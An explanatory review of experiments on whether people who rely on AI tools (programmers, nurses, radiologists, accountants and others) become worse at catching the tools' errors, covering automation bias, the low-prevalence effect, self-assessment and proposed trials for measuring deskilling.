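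Participants who rated their programming skill higher also fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. This fits the idea that doing a task teaches much of what a reviewer needs to know, but the evidence is thin, with only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The researchers also counted repairs, so some of the difference may be in the ability to fix defects rather than find them.

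People who often handed multi-step tasks to AI agents were not detectably better at catching silent defects in the agents' work than people who rarely did so. Like the accountant with her software, they may seldom have found out which outputs were wrong, since a silent defect may never become apparent.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) supports this explanation. In four experiments, people made repeated decisions with advice from an assistant that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. They learned to trust the assistant that was always right more than the one that was always wrong (67% of the time against 21%), but only when they received outside feedback on its accuracy. Without that feedback, people who used the assistant that was always wrong did not learn to distrust it.

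Feedback may have helped the programmers too. After three tasks, they saw how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 27.8% to 51.4%. They checked beyond the compulsory tests about as often as before, but were more likely to recognise a defect. Few people become much better programmers within a single session, so some of them could probably have caught more defects from the start. By then, however, they had also practised this type of task, and one said the results made them suspect a trap. The paper gives no false-alarm rate, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from greater suspicion.

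### How quickly people stop looking

A visible failure seemed to make the programmers more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the next task, but 1 of 11 that came after one correct task in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the two groups had different tasks, so the researchers treat the result as suggestive. Overall, the programmers also fixed about the same share of silent defects before a visible failure (38.9%) as after one (40%).

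Still, the idea that people pay less attention as they get used to a system predates the main study. The same researchers interviewed 12 regular AI users beforehand, and one said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Human-factors researchers had measured a related effect in the early 1990s.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine detected a constant share of malfunctions for some people, either high or low, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people with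 the varying one.

The study compared steady reliability with changing reliability, so it does not show that good performance by itself makes people complacent. Changing reliability may give people a reason to keep watching, much as a visible failure seems to have done for the programmers.

Parasuraman and colleagues also had people do the monitoring task alone, with no steering or fuel to attend to. They detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. They could recognise a malfunction when they looked, so their misses in the full simulation were lapses of attention.

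Divided attention explains only part of why the programmers missed most of the silent defects, since they reviewed one function at a time with nothing else competing for their attention. A malfunction on a simulated display is visible to anyone who looks, but a programmer has to think of a test before a silent defect becomes visible. Removing distractions would therefore probably help people catch display malfunctions more than silent defects.

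### Doctors and nurses with good and bad advice

Researchers have tested how well clinical training protects staff from wrong AI advice. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes one such test, in which the researchers gave ten past intensive-care cases to 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses. The participants rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. They did this without AI, with an AI's percentage estimate of the risk of an emergency, with the AI's notes on the patient's vital signs, or with both.

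The researchers scored the ratings by how well they separated patients who had an emergency from those who did not. Participants did 53% to 67% better with the most accurate AI predictions than without AI, and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. A score 100% worse means that participants were equally concerned about both groups, and a score worse than that means that they were more concerned about the patients without an emergency. Adding notes to the predictions made no significant difference.

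Participants without AI had handled some of these cases easily. They had the clinical knowledge to judge the patient but did not use it when the prediction was wrong. The researchers suggest that the prediction changed how people thought about the case, and that people could not reliably tell good predictions from bad ones. They do not think participants were careless or deliberately left the decision to the AI. However, the figures describe the best and worst predictions, and nearly all the participants were students, so the results don't show how much a typical error would harm an experienced nurse's judgement.

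Dratsch and colleagues, whose study Sánchez reviews, compared radiologists with different levels of experience. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how likely a finding is to be cancer. They saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust, and made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

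| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were correct, the three groups were almost equally accurate, so a hospital with a reliable system would see little difference between its junior and senior radiologists. When the suggestions were wrong, the senior radiologists were more accurate than the junior ones, but even the most experienced got more than half of these mammograms wrong. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, by contrast, experienced recruiters did worse than their less experienced colleagues.

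The table compares wrong advice with right advice, and some of the accuracy in the middle column may be due to the suggestions. To find out whether wrong advice is worse than none, researchers also need people's unaided answers. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study that included these. The 223 health professionals were significantly less accurate with wrong AI recommendations than without AI.

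*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared 46 physicians' answers with and without a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% without the model to 82.6% with it. But when a physician had been right alone and the model disagreed, the physician kept the right answer only 64.6% of the time and otherwise switched to a wrong one. A lack of medical knowledge is not a good explanation for these switches, because the physicians had already reached the right answer on their own.

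Citations had a strong effect on whether physicians gave way.

| | Model's advice without a supporting citation | Model's advice with one |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong physician adopts the model's correct advice | 34% | 77% |
| Right physician resists the model's wrong advice | 92% | 35% |

Physicians treated a citation as a reason to believe the advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. They also became worse at telling right advice from wrong, since the d′ calculated from these figures falls from about 1.0 without a citation to about 0.35 with one. This comparison is rough because the two rows cover different cases, and advice with a citation may have differed from advice without one in other ways. A citation makes an answer easier to check only if the reader opens the source and sees whether it supports the claim.

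### Poor performance is not the same as decline

None of these experiments can show that people have become worse at catching errors over the years, because that would require earlier scores. In several cases, the poor results also appeared too soon for disuse to explain them. The radiologists were using a product they believed to be new, and the people in the flight simulation became worse monitors within about 20 minutes. The beginners who missed most of the silent defects may never have learned to find them. Shi and colleagues' assisted groups corrected fewer errors than people who answered the same questions alone that summer, but that comparison doesn't show how either group would have done some years earlier.

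*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that compares doctors who receive erroneous advice from a language model with doctors who receive error-free advice. This design can isolate the immediate effect of wrong advice on diagnosis. But the comparison cannot reveal any skill the doctors have already lost, because random assignment spreads that loss evenly across the two groups.

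Comparing a recent catch rate with an older one from a different experiment can't show that people have become worse at catching errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, catch rates varied widely from one defect to another, even with the same agent and participants from the same pool. A gap between two studies years apart could therefore be due entirely to which errors the researchers chose.

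## Does using AI make people worse at catching errors later?

People who use AI while learning something new often learn less, and in one randomised experiment they were especially weak at finding faults. But nobody has shown that people who can already catch an AI system's errors get worse at it after months or years of using the system. The studies that come closest tested beginners, tested people within minutes of using AI, or had no comparison group.

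To answer the question, a researcher would have some people work with the AI while others practised the same work another way. Weeks or months later, everyone would judge new cases without AI help. The accountant would see the software's reports as usual, but no program would flag suspicious entries for her. The delay lets the researcher tell a lasting change from tiredness or a habit that soon wears off.

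### Two quantities that are easy to confuse

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) defines two quantities for research of this kind. The definitions concern tools that help people judge whether a claim is true, but they also apply when people use an automated checker to review an AI system's work.

The *Epistemic Transfer Effect*, or ETE, is the difference that earlier practice with AI makes to later performance without it. In simplified form,

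ETE(c, k) = average later accuracy after practice c − average later accuracy after practice k

where c is practice with the AI and k is some other way of spending the time. Both groups take the same delayed test on new cases.

The *Tool-Removal Cost*, or TRC, is the difference the tool makes now to people who have practised with it:

TRC(c) = average accuracy with the tool − average accuracy without it

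Both averages come from people who have had practice c, and chance decides who has the tool for which cases.

Suppose a firm randomly divides its reviewers into three groups. For three months, one group reviews reports with an AI checker, another reviews them by hand, and the third does unrelated work. The table shows the share of reports each group judges correctly. The numbers are invented, and those for the later test follow an example from Trattner.

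| | At the start, without the checker | After three months, with the checker | After three months, without it | Two weeks later, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed with the checker | 60% | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Reviewed by hand | 60% | | 70% | 70% |
| Did other work | 60% | | 60% | 60% |

The removal cost is 90 − 70, or 20 points. The reviewers have improved by 10 points since the start, though a manager who saw only the 20-point drop might conclude that the checker had ruined their skills. The ETE compared with reviewing by hand is 0, so they learned as much with the checker as they would have without it. Compared with doing other work, the ETE is +10. If the firm then bought a perfect checker, the removal cost would rise to 30 points without any change in the reviewers.

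A negative ETE doesn't prove a loss of skill either. If the group that worked by hand had reached 80%, the ETE against that group would be −10, even though the reviewers with the checker had improved. Those reviewers would have missed some learning without losing any skill. To show deskilling, the firm would need to find that reviewers had fallen below their own earlier score, on a test of equal difficulty, and had fallen further than the comparison group.

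Trattner's own data show how hard it is to measure either quantity. In that study, 552 American adults practised judging ten health claims. One group saw an AI's verdict first, another saw evidence from the AI and was asked for a judgement before seeing its verdict, and the rest worked from sources alone. Straight afterwards, the two AI groups judged four claims with the AI and then four without it, and their accuracy dropped by about 19 and 28 points. These drops can't be attributed solely to removing the AI, because everyone judged the unaided claims last, when they may have been tired. About eight days later, 474 of the participants judged sixteen new claims without AI. The difference between the two AI groups was inconclusive, and since every group had practised, the study could not show whether anyone had gained or lost skill. The AI was also always right, so nobody had practised catching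 its mistakes.

### Developers learning a new library

The closest randomised experiment comes from Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They recruited 52 developers who had used Python for more than a year but had never used Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) that helps a program do several things at once. All of them could search the web, and a randomly chosen half could also use an AI assistant.

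The developers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. In one, they wrote a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran. In the other, they wrote code to retrieve records and handle missing ones. The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, could see the developer's code, and could write a complete and correct solution to either task. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz on Trio without AI.

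The developers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the others averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and supported the work through its fellowship programme. Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The difference is about three-quarters of a standard deviation and is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.010). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

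Shen and Tamkin chose the questions with supervision in mind. The questions tested whether people understood the concepts behind Trio, could follow what code did, and could debug, meaning identify an error and explain it. The gap was largest on the debugging questions, though Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison. They suggest that developers learn to debug by getting stuck. Participants without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group, and had to resolve them on their own. More of their errors also came from misunderstanding Trio, such as failing to make the program wait for an operation.

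Some people used AI and still did well. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then left all the code to it | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to debug or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
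| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The developers who asked the AI to check their code had the lowest scores. Checking is the part of the work most like supervision, so one would expect developers who handed it over to learn the least about it. But there were only four of them, and because developers chose how to use the AI, those who were already struggling may have asked for more help. Anthropic notes that this analysis does not show that one way of working caused better learning than another.

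The experiment is evidence of never-skilling. None of the developers had used Trio before, so they had no knowledge of it to lose, and those with AI learned less about it than those without. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure whether this difference lasted. The developers without AI might have forgotten most of what they had learned within a month, or the AI users might have caught up the next time they needed Trio.

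### From debugging questions to an AI's errors

A debugging question is only a proxy for catching an AI's mistakes. It usually tells the reader, or at least hints, that something is wrong, while a reviewer has to notice the one bad output among many good ones. The quiz did not ask anyone to accept or reject the assistant's work, so it gives no hit rate, false-alarm rate or d′. A reviewer also needs to know how a particular system tends to fail, and the developers with AI may have had a better chance to learn that. The gap between the groups was smallest on code reading, which Shen and Tamkin also consider essential for verifying AI-written code. The quiz is therefore only indirect evidence that people who learn with AI will supervise it less well.

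Soon after the paper appeared, the software engineer Sean Goedecke criticized it in *How does AI impact skill formation?* He accepts the main finding and thinks it obvious that people learn less when they give a whole problem to a model. He objects more to the finding on speed. Many of the AI users retyped the assistant's code by hand instead of pasting it, and he calculates that, excluding them, the AI users were 25% faster. This objection matters little for the quiz, since the people who retyped the code scored no better than those who pasted it.

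Goedecke also argues that people who work faster get more chances to learn. If developers with AI learn 75% as much from each task, they would need to complete a third more tasks in the same time to learn as much overall. Goedecke made up the 75% figure, but it happens to match the ratio between the two quiz scores. Saving two minutes in 25 allows only about 9% more tasks, far short of a third, while the 25% speed-up would roughly make up the difference. However, the calculation works only if learning adds up from one task to the next. If people learn debugging by fixing errors themselves, completing more tasks without encountering any errors won't teach it.

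He also asks why the researchers used GPT-4o when better models existed, and agrees with another commentator that the participants had little incentive to learn Trio. A better model would probably have changed the speed more than the quiz scores, because GPT-4o could already solve both tasks. The lack of incentive is a stronger objection. Developers without AI had to learn something about Trio to finish the tasks, whatever their motivation, while those with AI did not. Someone who expected to maintain the code for years might have read it more carefully. Shen and Tamkin call for studies of new workers inside real companies.

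### Four weeks of judging the news

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed people for longer and tested something closer to error detection. Participants judged whether news items, each a picture with a headline, were real or fake. An AI had generated the fake ones.

The study had three sessions, two weeks apart. In each, people first judged four items alone. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the correct answer, and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items without the chatbot. Of the 105 people who started, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded 10 for failing attention checks, which left 67.

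The chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 points while people were using it. On the new items that came straight afterwards, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Rani and colleagues emphasise this drop and warn that AI may degrade people's ability to detect misinformation in the long term. But people also judged items at the start of the later sessions, after two weeks without the chatbot. Compared with the start of the first session, their accuracy was 3.4 points higher in the second and 6.8 points lower in the third. Both differences could be due to chance. For the 6.8-point drop, the 95% confidence interval ran from a drop of 15.3 points to a gain of 1.7. These scores are better evidence about whether there was a lasting change, and they are consistent with no change. Much of the larger drop seen straight after chatbot use may have come from tiredness, or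 from a habit of relying on the chatbot that wore off between sessions.

The study also had no group that judged the news for four weeks without a chatbot. Such a group might have gotten worse too, for instance out of boredom. Rani and colleagues acknowledge that they would need this comparison to find the reason for the decline.

The pattern of mistakes is still worrying because people seem to have become worse at telling real news from fake, at least for the rest of the session. On the items that came straight after the chatbot, accuracy on fake news fell by about 13 points every two weeks, while accuracy on real news hardly changed. If people had only become more trusting, they would also have accepted more real items, which would have raised their accuracy on real news.

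The chatbot's conversational strategy may have affected how much people learned. When it asked guiding questions, people tended to do better on fake items afterwards (a correlation of 0.29), although they did slightly worse during the conversation. But the researchers classified conversations by 21 strategies, and with that many comparisons, a few correlations are likely to look important by chance.

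Participants in this study did not practise catching the chatbot's errors, because the researchers had tested it on 55 items beforehand and removed the six it got wrong. A chatbot that was sometimes wrong might have made people more alert, or might have taught them false rules for spotting fakes.

### Less confident, but not necessarily less able

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* surveyed students and staff on a university campus in Germany three times over about six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. Participants answered separate questions about solving problems and checking answers. The table shows how many said they could do each.

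| | First survey | Second survey | Third survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve difficult problems on their own | 90.0% | 85.7% | 72.7% |
| Check answers to difficult problems | 85.7% | 91.4% | 68.1% |
| Solve complex problems on their own | 70.0% | 66.7% | 63.6% |
| Check answers to complex problems | 65.0% | 72.7% | 59.1% |

Over the same period, the share of participants who used AI every day rose from 52% to 96%. Together, the two trends are only weak evidence of deskilling because the samples are tiny. In the third survey, one person accounts for more than four percentage points. Some people left between surveys and others joined, so part of the change may come from asking different people. There was no comparison group, and the researchers ran no statistical tests.

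Even a large and reliable fall in confidence would not show a fall in ability. Someone who has caught an AI in several subtle mistakes may feel less sure of her checking because she has learned how hard it is. High confidence is also poor evidence of ability. In the third survey, 93.8% of those who rated their answer to the hardest problem believed it was correct, but only 47.8% of the answers were. (Only people who had used ChatGPT gave the rating, so the two figures may cover different people.) The researchers say they did not test anyone's ability to check, and suggest that future studies give people AI solutions with deliberate errors and see who finds them.

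### When AI did no harm

Using AI doesn't always leave people worse off. In *Learning with AI Assistance* (Karny, Mayer and colleagues, 2024), 189 people played a computer game in which they intercepted moving targets worth different numbers of points. An AI could mark the best place to click next. One group saw the AI's suggestions only in the first half of the game, another only in the second half, a third throughout and a fourth never.

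Karny and colleagues found that the AI's suggestions improved play while they were on the screen but neither harmed nor improved learning. Players who lost the AI halfway through did not fall back to a beginner's level, nor did they do better than players who had never had it. Players still had to follow the targets and make every move themselves, which may have kept them in practice. But the game lasted only sixteen minutes, and the study measured how well people played, not whether they could spot a bad suggestion.

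Other studies of later unaided work also suggest that the effect depends on how people use the AI. In *Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026)*, a study of logical reasoning, heavy users of AI did worse than comparable people, while light users did about as well as matched people who used none. People chose how much help to ask for, so some heavy users may have been weaker reasoners to begin with. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports that AI improved performance while people had it but gave them no reliable advantage afterwards. Those who did best with it tended to do worse without it (a correlation of −0.31 among 97 people).

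Some of the harm may also come from people trying less hard. Trattner cites *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), which reports randomised experiments in mathematics and reading where people performed worse and persisted less immediately after brief help from an AI. A reviewer who gives up sooner will miss errors that take several checks to find, even if she knows how to make those checks. But these experiments did not test reviewers, and the drop in persistence could disappear by the next day.

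Delayed tests are rarer. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* describes a study of chess training in which students who could get AI help on demand learned less, and the difference remained weeks after the training ended. Trattner also describes a study by Strömberg and colleagues, which used 30 months of data on 26,811 Chinese secondary students and estimated that those who took up AI got higher homework marks but lower marks in closed-book exams. These results make it harder to dismiss the effect on learners as temporary. But they concern playing chess and sitting exams, so they are evidence about task competence, and mostly about never-skilling.

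### A trial that could measure the loss

Gan and Gan propose a trial that would follow working reviewers for long enough to see whether their skills fade. An organisation would introduce an AI checking tool to its teams one after another, in a random order. Every team would take a test before the first team got the tool and at regular intervals afterwards. In each test, reviewers would look for known errors in new cases without the tool.

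Suppose an accounting firm has three offices and tests them every six months, just before the next office adopts the tool. The table shows how long each office has used the tool at each test.

| | First test | Second test | Third test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | Not yet | 6 months | 12 months |
| Office B | Not yet | Not yet | 6 months |
| Office C | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet |

A harder third test or the start of the busy season would lower scores in all three offices, including Office C. If scores fall most in Office A, less in Office B and not at all in Office C, the tool is the more likely cause. A before-and-after comparison such as the Polish colonoscopy study can't separate the tool's effect from these other causes. With only three offices, one good or bad team could still skew the results, so a real trial would need many more offices.

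The trial would also record how much practice and training each reviewer gets. As in Gan's equation, a reviewer loses part of her skill each period and new practice replaces some of it, but here training also replaces some. Gan and Gan measure the skill as the part of her unaided d′ squared that comes from trained expertise. That part is 2.46 for the trained reviewers in their earlier example, who catch half of the errors at a 5% false-alarm rate. If those reviewers lost 15% of it each period and replaced none, it would fall to 2.09 after one period and 1.28 after four. At the same false-alarm rate, they would catch about 45% of the errors after one period and 34% after four. The 15% is an assumption. The trial would estimate the real rate, but it would have to pool many reviewers' scores to detect a loss of that size in one period.

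Gan and Gan predict that the tool will reduce later error detection only if people get so much less practice that their skill fades faster than they rebuild it. If scores held steady even though people practised less, skill in that job may fade slowly. The organisation could also test a remedy by giving extra training to some randomly chosen teams and seeing whether it prevents the decline.

The proposed trial introduces a tool that checks work, whereas the accountant's software also does the work. To study her case, a firm could introduce that software to its offices in random order. It could prepare reports from the software in advance, some with known errors, so that offices without the software could also take the test.

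Nobody has yet published the results of a trial testing whether reviewers who can catch an AI system's mistakes today will catch fewer after a year or two of routinely relying on it than similar colleagues who did not.

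## Why is the loss of supervisory competence harder to see?

A firm whose accountants have forgotten how to close the books will find out the first time its software goes down. A firm whose reviewers have stopped recognising the software's mistakes may not find out for years, because the mistakes are rare and nobody records the ones that get through. Reviewers also tend to overrate their own checking, and people miss more errors when errors are rare, even if they have lost no skill. Some of these explanations follow from arithmetic or logic, while others rest on experiments of varying quality.

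### The arithmetic of rare errors

Suppose the accountant reviews 500 reports a year and 1% of them, or five, contain an error. At first she catches 80% of the errors, but some years later only 50%. The firm corrects every wrong report she rejects.

| | She catches 80% | She catches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught in a year | 4 | 2.5 |
| Errors missed in a year | 1 | 2.5 |
| Reports that are right after her review | 99.8% | 99.5% |

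Clients now receive two and a half times as many wrong reports, but the share of correct reports has fallen by only 0.3 percentage points. Even if she approved every report without reading it, 99% would still be correct.

Counting the errors a reviewer catches in a single year doesn't help much either, because the number of errors varies by chance. A reviewer who still catches 80% of errors will catch two or fewer in about 24% of years, and one whose rate has fallen to 50% will catch four or more about as often.

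To be reasonably sure that the share of errors she catches has fallen from 80% to 50%, a tester would need to see how she handled nearly 40 errors before the fall and nearly 40 after it. Only one report in a hundred contains an error, so she sees five a year, and collecting each set would take almost eight years of reviews. Detecting an equal fall in her unaided work would also take about 40 cases before and 40 after, but the firm could collect them in a few days because every entry she makes by hand tests her task competence.

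This argument needs no experiment, but it depends on the error rate and is strongest for systems that are already reliable. If 20% of the reports were wrong, the same decline would cut her catches from 80 a year to 50, and the share of right reports would drop from 96% to 90%. Somebody would probably notice that. Errors are common in some kinds of work with AI. The models that Shi and colleagues tested got about a third of their questions wrong.

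### Errors that nobody counts

The firm could not fill in that table from its own records. To work out how many reports are right after review, it would have to know how many errors she missed, and a missed error goes into the files as an approved report. The firm sees only her catches:

errors caught = reports × error rate × catch rate

If her catches fall from 4 a year to 2.5, her catch rate may have dropped to 50%. Or the supplier may have improved the software, so that only 0.625% of reports are wrong and she still catches 80% of about three errors a year, which is also 2.5. A manager who has just paid for the new version will probably prefer the second explanation. Both could be partly true, and the manager cannot tell from the count alone.

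Some missed errors come to light later, but even then they are hard to count. When a radiologist finds a cancer on a mammogram, a colleague can check whether it was already visible on the previous mammogram. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, note that estimates of missed cancers range from 10% to 35%, and that the result depends on whether the reviewer knows about the later cancer.

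Unrecorded misses could also affect the AI system. Developers commonly train models on human feedback, and Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which training reinforces the effects of poor oversight. If the accountant's approvals went into the software's training data, the misbooked loan payment would count as an example of good work.

The equation implies that a falling count is ambiguous, but only field studies could show how often managers misread one.

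### Switching the system off

An outage accidentally tests task competence because people have to work without the tool. The accounting firm discovered how much its staff had forgotten when it gave up its software for fixed assets. Researchers use the same method deliberately. Sánchez searched the clinical literature for evidence that doctors lose skill after working with AI and found only one study with direct evidence, the Polish colonoscopy study, which compared examinations done with the AI off.

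An outage of the AI that does the work cannot directly test supervisory competence, because it leaves nothing to supervise. The failure of a separate checking tool can partly test it, because the AI keeps producing work to review. Gan and Gan describe an organisation that uses AI to help maintain a software service. Its staff review each change, but an automated analysis service does much of the detailed checking. If the analysis service goes down, the changes keep coming and the staff have to judge them unaided.

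Even during an outage, the reviewers' lack of skill may not show. Gan and Gan point out that code can compile when a scanner has failed to analyse it, so production can continue without the check. The reviewers then have to rely on their supervisory competence, but the errors they miss are no easier to notice than any others, so nobody learns how good that competence is unless somebody later finds those errors.

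An AI outage can still be a warning sign of lost supervisory competence, because doing the work and reviewing it draw on overlapping skills. If a firm discovers during an outage that its accountants can no longer close the books, it has good reason to test how well they review the AI's work too.

### How well people judge their own checking

Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* that experts who work with AI may not notice their own decline. Someone who has stopped doing a task altogether knows that she is out of practice. A surgeon with an AI assistant has stopped practising some of the thinking, but he still operates and the operations still go well, so he has no obvious reason to think that his judgement has weakened.

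Macnamara and colleagues present this as a theoretical argument and report no experiment. They set aside complacency and automation bias because they expect both to disappear when the automation does. Their examples mostly concern task competence, such as a radiologist's ability to detect subtle abnormalities, but the argument applies at least as well to supervision. The accountant approves reports every day and hardly ever hears that one was wrong, which she could easily take as proof that she checks them well.

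Experiments on self-assessment support part of this. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues gave people 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (2024). In the second of two experiments, 245 people used ChatGPT and 207 worked alone. Everyone rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100 and estimated their total score at the end. They were promised extra pay for an accurate estimate.

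| | With ChatGPT | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions right, out of 20 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| People's own estimate | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Average confidence in right answers | 86 | 78 |
| Average confidence in wrong answers | 83 | 73 |

In their first experiment, Fernandes and colleagues found that ChatGPT users overestimated their scores more than people in an older study who had worked alone. That difference was no longer clear when they recruited both groups themselves. People with ChatGPT overestimated their score by 3.8 points, and people without it by 3.9. The title of Aalto University's news release about the study, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, therefore goes further than the data.

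The confidence ratings are closer to measuring supervision, because a person who accepts ChatGPT's answer is judging that it is right. But the ratings gave little warning of wrong answers. People with ChatGPT were more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure for people without ChatGPT was 61%, but they were less confident in their wrong answers than people with it.

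The first experiment also showed that people learned little about the system's reliability by using it. Participants had to consult ChatGPT on every question. Beforehand, they guessed on average that it would get 16.5 of the 20 right on its own. Afterwards, their average guess rose to 17.7, although the true figure was about 13.7 and they had just seen it get roughly one question in three wrong. Both averages are rough because some people entered impossible numbers. Those who rated their own technical knowledge of AI highly were, if anything, slightly worse at estimating their scores.

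*Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026) found similar overconfidence when people tried to spot deepfakes (fake videos made with AI). Participants were more confident than accurate on two sets of videos, and on one set their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. But they rated their confidence only once per set, so the study cannot show whether they were more confident about the videos they judged correctly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, too, most programmers who missed a silent defect were highly confident in their work.

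People may also underestimate how much practice they are giving up. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants chose whether to do simple tasks alone or with AI, and used AI significantly more often than people had predicted. The gap was largest on the easiest tasks, where AI saved no measurable time or effort.

But AI doesn't always distort people's view of their own ability. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026), 704 people practised fractions, most of them with an AI assistant, and then took a test without AI. Those who had practised with AI predicted their unaided scores about as accurately as those who had not, and every group slightly underestimated itself. By contrast, the Turkish students who practised with an ordinary chatbot did not realise that it had hurt their exam results. The fractions assistant gave only guidance unless people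 asked for the answer, which may have left them with a better idea of what they could do alone.

There is therefore fairly good evidence that people are poor judges of whether a particular answer is right, with or without AI. The evidence on whether experts notice their own decline is much weaker, because none of these experiments followed anyone whose checking was getting worse.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

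The accountant's catch rate can fall because errors have become rare, as well as because she has lost skill. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target and say whether it was there. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, when the share of images with a target dropped from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%. Researchers have since found the same effect in searches for letters, road hazards, weapons in baggage and signs of cancer.

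Evans and colleagues tested this in a working hospital. Over nine months, they slipped 100 old mammograms into the normal workload of 14 radiologists, under invented names. Half showed a cancer that doctors had since confirmed, and half were healthy. Even with the extra cases, only about 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read showed cancer. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in one session of about three hours, knowing they were in a study.

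| | In ordinary work, about 1% with cancer | In the study session, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases reported as abnormal | 20% | 27% |

The radiologists missed 15 cancers in ordinary work, and all six readers in the later session found seven of those. So the radiologists as a group could see them. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than the rarity of cancer. An ideal experiment was impossible, since radiologists would notice at once if half of their patients had cancer. But the radiologists believed that the patients in the ordinary work were real, so they presumably tried harder there.

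Most of the effect seems to come from a change in people's threshold for reporting a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to distinguish targets from non-targets (d′) hardly changed, and the small difference could be due to chance. Professionals shifted their threshold about as much as novices did.

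A shift in threshold could explain the accountant's whole decline. If the software improved and she became less suspicious, so that her false-alarm rate fell from 20% to 5%, her catch rate could fall from about 80% to 50% with no loss of skill. She would then catch fewer errors both because there were fewer to catch and because her threshold was higher. A manager could mistake this for deskilling, or overlook real deskilling that happened at the same time. Her false alarms would help to distinguish deskilling from a shift in threshold, since a higher threshold reduces them and deskilling does not necessarily do so.

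Lapses of attention also contribute to misses. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. This may be compatible with a change in threshold, because someone who answers "nothing there" without really looking will find fewer targets and raise fewer false alarms, much like someone with a higher threshold. Neither mind wandering nor a higher threshold involves a lost ability.

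The effect is among the best-supported findings in this area, but it may be smaller in real reviewing than in the laboratory. Caruso and colleagues found a much larger shift in experiments where people were told after every trial whether they had been right. People apparently learn to expect nothing when they are constantly told there was nothing to find. In some experiments on road hazards and blood cells, the shift disappeared without such feedback. The accountant gets hardly any feedback, so she may be less affected. Smaller studies also reported larger shifts, which suggests that studies with weak results may have gone unpublished. But radiologists don't usually learn straight away whether they were right, and they still missed far more cancers in ordinary work. All of this research concerns looking for something in an image, and the effect may differ when people look for a wrong figure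 in a balanced report.

### Better checkers and weaker reviewers

Automated checkers can make the problem worse. In a mathematical model by Gan and Gan, an organisation that buys a better checker may sensibly decide to keep less human skill, so its reviewers are least skilled when its results are best.

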